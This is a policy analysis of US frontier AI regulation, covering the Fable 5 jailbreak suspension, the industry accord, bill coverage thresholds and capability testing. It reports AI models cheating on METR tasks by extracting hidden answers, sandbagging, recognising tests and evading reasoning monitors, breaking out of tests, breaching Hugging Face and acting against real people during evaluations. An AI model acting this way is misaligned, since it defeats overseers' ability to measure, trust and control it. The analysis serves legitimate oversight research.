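The case involved a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this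 conclusion, but it named the models it tested, while the officials' letter gave no details of their concern.

Kessler told the committee that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless officials relied on other evidence or wanted a stricter standard. Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent a suspension three days after it.

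On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter described by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

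Lutnick's terms covered much more than the jailbreak. In his letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". In its own list of commitments, Anthropic included early government access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research.

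Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first criterion. The government has not adopted the standard, and an official could reasonably have reached a different conclusion if they worried more about what Fable 5 might do next than about what Amazon had shown.

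### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After models from several companies broke out of tests over the summer, the White House turned to a voluntary agreement. The accord of 29 September, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

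The auditor judges only whether a company's controls work as intended, and the accord sets no test of whether a model is safe enough to release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also establishes no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could pass their audits with very different controls.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. A definition for official correspondence would not subject any model to legal requirements.

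Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and senior officials from the War Department and the federal personnel office. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027.

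Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and added deadlines to the accord. Hashim and colleagues reported that the force had set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors. According to the White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to that date. They also agreed to form their internal teams by then, to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, and to "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. A company that missed these dates would break a promise to the president, but the accord provides no penalty.

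### Does release already require approval?

Hashim and colleagues say in passing that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They offer no evidence for this, but some exists.

When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. The same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". In July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools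 at its disposal if they did not follow the path in the June order.

That is a credible threat, and a company planning an expensive launch would probably rather wait a month than risk losing the model three days after release. But it is not an approval requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing the government's permission and lost the model afterwards, as happens under a halt order. It needed a license during the 18-day suspension, but only to serve foreign nationals. OpenAI agreed to a request, and nothing published about the episode shows that a public launch would have been illegal. No general rule requires developers to apply for approval, and there is no published standard for granting it.

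The evidence also comes from June and July, while the claim is about December, and the accord signed in between has no approval step. The claim would be much stronger if every leading company had since waited for clearance, and it would be wrong if one had launched a covered frontier model over the government's objection. On present evidence, the administration has an informal veto, which it has used against one company and another chose not to test.

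Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the country lacks both a trusted, standardized process for evaluating frontier models and proportionate remedies when problems appear. Members of Congress raised similar objections. Jayapal called the enforcement ad hoc, and Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

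### What an order cannot do

An executive order directs how agencies use the powers and money that Congress has already given them. The president cannot use one to create a new fine for skipping a safety test or a new right for victims to sue. The June order depends on available appropriations and creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A statute could require every developer above a threshold to submit its models for testing. It could also fund the testers, set the grounds for refusal and a deadline for the decision, let a company appeal, and displace state law. A later president can revoke an order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's, while repealing a statute takes another act of Congress.

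Borrowed powers also tend to fit the problem badly. Export law concerns foreigners, but a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American uses it. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving American users, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's network, and the order would have done little about the stated danger. Export controls would be weaker still against open-weight models, because the rules exempt software that is already widely distributed. It is also hard to see how they would apply to a model that only American staff use inside the company, even though the Hugging Face breach began with an internal test.

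Acting without a new statute let the executive branch move quickly. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after launch, without a hearing or a judge. A new law could reduce that freedom. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, contends that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is today. How much power the government would lose depends on whether a new law left its export powers intact, and on whether those powers cover access to a model at all.

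## How do the bills decide which models and companies they cover?

Trump's June order leaves the National Security Agency to decide, using a classified test, which models are capable enough to be covered. A statute with fines or licenses would need a definition that companies could apply to themselves. The bills in Congress decide coverage by how much compute was used to train a model, how much money a company earns or spends, what the model can do, or some combination of these.

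### Training compute

To estimate training compute in advance, a developer needs the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens in the training data, D. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The usual estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

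Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Its developer reported 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, so the main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of 10^26.

Outsiders can check such a figure against the chip time used. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million hours of chip time for that run, which implies roughly 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a believable rate for the chips it used. If a company reported half its actual token count to stay under a legal threshold, its cloud bills would show about twice the computing that the formula predicts.

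Now take Juniper, the imaginary model that helps a novice make a virus. Suppose it has 400 billion parameters, all in use for every token, and learns from 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4% below a line at 10^26. The company then applies reinforcement learning, in which Juniper attempts problems in mathematics or programming, software scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another six. If Juniper writes and learns from 2 trillion tokens, this stage adds:

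8 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 6.4 × 10^24 operations

The total is now 1.024 × 10^26, just over the line.

The FRONTIER Act would cover Juniper at that point. The U.S. House text counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has no such list. It covers a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Most readers would take that to include both stages, but a company that wants to avoid coverage might argue otherwise.

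Even the FRONTIER Act is ambiguous, because it does not specify whether writing the attempts counts as training. If Juniper had written only 1.5 trillion tokens, its total would be 1.008 × 10^26 with the writing included and 9.96 × 10^25 without it.

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold without misreporting anything. It can distill its own large model into a small one, and neither bill has a rule for adding the large model's compute to the small one's total. Or it can run a finished model for longer on each question, which often improves the answers and happens after the compute has been counted.

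### Revenue, spending and training cost

A company's revenue is easier to check than its compute, because it keeps accounts that auditors already inspect. A revenue threshold also gives small firms certainty. A start-up with ten employees and $2 million in the bank knows that a billion-dollar threshold does not apply to it. But revenue measures commercial success, and a company's best-selling model may not be its most dangerous one.

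The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts these developers by revenue and AI spending. A *large* frontier developer must have had both more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A *very large* one must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. A summary that gives only the revenue figures makes the tiers look much wider than they are, because thousands of American companies take in $50 million over three years but very few spend $1 billion on AI.

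The revenue test also creates a gap. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on research and sold nothing would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor each year. Yet a company with no product may be using a powerful model only internally, where outsiders are least likely to notice a problem.

Companies might also try to split revenue and spending among several firms. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer together with its affiliates, but it defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly. This is probably a drafting error, and a few words would fix it.

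Lieu and Moran's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has no such gap, because it defines an affiliate as any entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing U.S. price of cloud computing, which the Secretary of Homeland Security determines.

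If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million pays for 40 million hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 operations. Juniper's original run would cost about $167 million, so the bill would cover Juniper even though the run falls short of 10^26 operations. If rental prices halved, the run would cost about $83 million and the bill would no longer cover Juniper, unless the later training brought the cost back above $100 million. A dollar threshold therefore covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper.

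"Develop" may also cover more than "train". A company usually runs many experiments before its main training run, and the bill does not make clear whether their cost counts.

The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. This test is hard to apply to a search engine or office program that uses a model as one component, because somebody has to decide how much of the revenue came from the model. If "such technology" means one system, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year and might escape coverage for its first months on the market. The Secretary could avoid that result by treating successive versions as one technology, but the bill does not require this.

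The bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to third parties, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. A company that made its money from older products could argue that an unreleased model was not covered because the company had not made it available to anyone.

### What the model can do

A capability threshold avoids this guesswork about size and cost because it is based on the danger itself. But a developer must test a model to know whether it crosses the threshold, and users sometimes discover abilities that the testers missed. Officials need access to the model to check the result. A developer that would rather not be covered also has an incentive to test half-heartedly.

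The Sanders-Casar ban uses a capability threshold, but published accounts of its wording differ. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court could find that models already on sale met that description. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the sponsors' definition as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Stan (2026) describes the bill's text similarly in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

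A ban on systems that exceed people in most domains would be much narrower than one on systems that match them in many, but a court would still need a list of domains and a way to score them. A developer might know that its model is better than most accountants at accounting and worse than most plumbers at plumbing, but not whether building it was a crime. This uncertainty matters because some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to follow. The other half of the definition is no easier to apply, since nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could overthrow a government.

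The sponsors chose a compute threshold instead for their temporary pause. Stan reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the figure in the other bills. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is low enough to include models on the scale of the best ones from early 2023.

Hawley and Blumenthal also define superintelligence, and more strictly. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Under the Senate text, no developer's duties depend on whether its AI meets this definition. The Energy Department would use the definition when advising Congress on how close AI is to superintelligence.

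### The lines compared

| Proposal | Which models | Which companies or people |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024, lapsed) | More than 10^26 operations; general-purpose, or designed for outputs on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities; accessible to users in the United States | Anyone who develops, trains, fine-tunes or creates one |
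| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | More than 10^26 operations | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies one for commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations, including later training; general-purpose | Any entity that has trained one or begun to |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, in 36 months |
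| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | Same | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, in 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Operators that offer it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year; non-commercial providers exempt |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause and charters | 10^25 operations or more | Any company that builds or sells one would need a charter |
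| Sanders-Casar bill, permanent ban | Exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Everyone |

Three of these bills use the figure of 10^26 operations, but they would cover different companies. For example, a company might publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up with five employees might retrain it on legal documents, using 10^22 operations of its own. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the start-up would be a covered developer if the retraining counts as a substantial modification, and it would have to join the Energy Department's program on the same terms as the company that built the original. Under the FRONTIER Act, the original run also counts toward the start-up's version, so the start-up might become a frontier developer, but it would stay in the lowest tier without the revenue and spending required for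 a higher one. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the start-up.

The same bill could cover a large company that has never trained a model. It applies to an operator of "a system that incorporates such technology" if the operator earns enough, so a software firm that sells a popular assistant built on another company's model may have to be able to shut the assistant down. Covering such firms makes sense for a shutdown requirement, because the firm running a system may be the only one that can stop it quickly.

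The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Senator Mitt Romney introduced in December, would have allowed the Commerce Department to prohibit a model's deployment after a review. But it defines a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States", and a model awaiting its first release is not accessible to the public. The bill could therefore block a first release only if the developer's own staff count as users, or if officials take the planned release into account.

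The bill would also have covered specialized biology models, but with the same threshold as general models, 10^26 operations used in training. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion letters of DNA would take 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of that threshold. The same model would have exceeded the reporting threshold for biology models in Biden's executive order, 10^23 operations, by a factor of 24.

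### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable measure available for identifying general-purpose models that warrant further scrutiny. Capability generally rises with compute, which developers can estimate early and outsiders can verify. Because they accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, a model above the threshold would have to be reported and tested, and the test results would help decide what precautions it needed.

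The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that its model does not.

Hooker (2024) disagrees in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she headed the research lab at Cohere, which builds language models. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and that regulators who rely on a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size will do. Small models can outperform much larger ones when they have better data or methods. Techniques that developers apply after training, such as giving a model tools or more time to reason, can improve it considerably while adding little or nothing to the compute counted toward the threshold. She prefers thresholds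 that move over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

Heim and Koessler would reply that a filter does not have to predict what a model will do. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to pay for some tests. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, but nobody has to test a dangerous model below it, and distillation makes such models easier to build. Congress could lower the threshold, but more harmless models would then need testing, so it would have to keep the first requirement inexpensive.

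Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against some bills than others. Hawley and Blumenthal would require testing above 10^26, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, although requiring developers to hand over weights and training data on request is a heavy demand for a first step. Sanders and Casar would halt development above 10^25 before anyone had tested the particular model. At least during the pause, their bill would restrict models based on compute alone, so the weak link between compute and danger matters much more. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop the whole field until rules exist, and that a crude line is good enough for that.

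### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion or more a year, regardless of the compute used for any particular model. Financial regulators similarly supervise banks as institutions as well as the products they sell.

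Their case rests partly on where the risks arise. Poor security can let a thief copy any of a company's models, and a reckless research practice can cause harm before there is a finished model to classify. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026, a year after they wrote, fits this argument well. It resulted from how OpenAI ran an internal test, and a law that applied to OpenAI as a company could have set rules for such tests whether or not the model involved was covered.

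Company-based coverage also avoids having to decide whether Juniper's practice attempts counted as training, or whether a new version was a separate model. A large developer may have dozens of versions in use at once, and regulating each one separately would produce a lot of paperwork about models that hardly differ.

A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model by retraining an open-weight model on virology data, which could be done for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. Defenders of the threshold can reply that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first at the companies spending the most, so the government would get its earliest warning from them. That is plausible for abilities that depend on huge training runs, but less convincing for a specialized biological model. Early warning also offers no protection once a large developer has published its weights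 and others begin to alter them.

The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. Its compute line determines who is a frontier developer, but its strongest duties, which include outside assessment of governance and risk handling, fall only on very large companies. Because those duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute test and the money tests, the bill would miss a rich company that kept every model just under the 10^26 line and would impose much lighter duties on a poor one that went over it. Congress could close both gaps by applying the duties to companies that meet either the compute test or the money tests. The bill would then also cover the five-person start-up with its retrained legal model, unless it exempted small modifications.

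## Can a dangerous capability be measured well enough to put in a law?

The government can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine. Before it could hold one back as dangerous, it would need evidence of what the model can do, and that evidence is much better for some abilities than for others. Testers can now show fairly convincingly that a model can break into well-protected computers, but they can't yet do the same for biological weapons. They can't prove that a model lacks an ability in either field.

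### Building a threshold

Suppose Congress wants to stop models like Juniper from helping novices make a dangerous virus. Somebody first has to work out how a model would help, since a novice can already read textbooks and published papers. It might explain why an experiment failed, or pick the right materials from a catalog. Specialists call such an explanation a threat model. If it is wrong, perhaps because the real obstacle is buying the materials, tests based on it will measure the wrong capability.

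Testers then choose tasks that stand in for the harm, because they can't ask volunteers to make smallpox. Written questions are cheap and quick. Laboratory work with a harmless virus is closer to the real task but can take months.

Next, testers try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may switch off its safeguards, give it software tools, rewrite the instructions and let it work for longer. Without this effort, a model will look safer than it would be in the hands of a determined user.

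Finally, Congress, or an agency acting for it, would have to decide what score counts as dangerous, and no experiment can settle that. The danger depends partly on how many people would try to misuse the model, which lawmakers would not know. In biology, testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. If a hundred people a year tried to make a pathogen and 1% of them succeeded, a model that doubled the success rate would cause about one more attack a year, but it would cause none if nobody tried.

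### The lines OpenAI and Anthropic use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model at the High level removes obstacles that now keep attackers from operating on a large scale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

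Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage.

OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do by itself, so testers can watch it attempt the task. Anthropic's thresholds describe how much a model helps people, so a full test must compare people who have the model with people who don't. Both companies use terms that a court would find hard to apply, because nobody has settled how many systems count as "many" or how much help is significant.

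A company can tolerate that vagueness in its own policy, and two companies can treat similar models differently, but a statute would need to treat equally capable models the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify a program of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

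Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a company's line. In November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a law set its threshold at a doubling of the pace, the threshold would fall in the middle of METR's range. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because the published report leaves out some key findings.

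### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. Before it had proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and started monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on a rebuilt version. During OpenAI's new test,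 Astra also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws), which it can't have memorized.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

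This is strong evidence because another expert can rerun the exploit and see whether it works. It would support a legal finding that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in some hardened software. It is less clear whether the evidence meets OpenAI's own definition. The published examples cover one browser, one operating system and V8, and a company contesting the finding would question whether those count as "many" critical systems.

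The company could also cite an outside test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from challenges on real software and hardware, where Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model, and a statute that used such labels would have the same problem.

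OpenAI had little reason to contest the finding, because its framework allowed it to release Astra with stronger safeguards. It did so two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If a Critical rating had barred release, the company would have had an incentive to read "many" more strictly.

A threshold this high can also exclude models that cause real harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at the Critical level.

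### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on biology comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

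The main measure was whether people completed three tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the study's five individual tasks, most notably growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

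Hong and colleagues then pooled the results and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a somewhat lower chance of success and one more than double.

If a law set its threshold at a doubling, this trial could not show whether the models had crossed it. A threefold threshold would give a clearer answer, since the range ends below three. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it concerns a typical task, not the whole sequence.

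The trial was too small because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial using the same kind of statistical test would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A government could pay for a trial that size, but developers would probably release several new models before the results were ready.

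Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and laboratory tools have improved and novices may learn to use them better. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

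A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If a law had set its threshold at success in half of all attempts, the newer version would have crossed it and the first would not, although both were called Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference. A result of 3 successes in 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

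The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The results would support a finding that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access, but not that it can do the same to a bank's network.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The counts were 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve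 hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck. The remaining doubts are about the simulation, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. No security team was watching the network. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

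Zero Energy comes close to OpenAI's second route to Critical. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they devised new techniques to reach it. But OpenAI's definition requires an end-to-end attack, and these models began with access to the internal network. Courts could more easily apply a law that described a test instead of the real world. For example, the law could cover any model that takes over a government reference network in at least nine of twelve runs. However, the value of such a finding would depend on the quality of the network, and a fixed test would go out of date.

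A more realistic test can also be more dangerous to run. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only after tightening its controls. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

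### When a model cheats on the test

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Task length is the time a person takes to complete the task. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR calculates the time horizon by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

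METR (2026) could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
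| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law set its threshold at 24 hours, Sol would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Even under the usual rule, the range includes 24 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so none could support a legal finding by itself.

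Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do a programmer's job, but it makes less sense when testing whether the model is dangerous, because finding hidden files and exploiting bugs in a test are close to the skills of a hacker. A statute or regulation would have to set the scoring rule in advance, and other testers would need one too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and that all five cheated.

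METR still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but a court would have to weigh it as an expert judgment.

Some researchers think time horizons exaggerate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal OpenAI and Google data that he says show much shorter horizons on real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. METR has tried to address this with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker where success depends on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows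 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not detect a test.

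The same doubt applies to one of OpenAI's results for Astra. OpenAI built a simulated test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes the difference to better training, but Astra might also have recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

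These experiments concern a model's conduct more than its ability. A model that knows it is being tested could distort a capability test by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in its biology tests. OpenAI's own scores for the model hardly changed from its predecessor's, while Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements. Another group, SecureBio, found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

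Sandbagging could explain the disagreement, but so could differences among the tests. An official could cite these results to support almost any conclusion. Evidence that a model can detect when it is being tested cannot show that the model has crossed a capability threshold, but it does give officials a reason to trust low scores less.

### Who has to prove what

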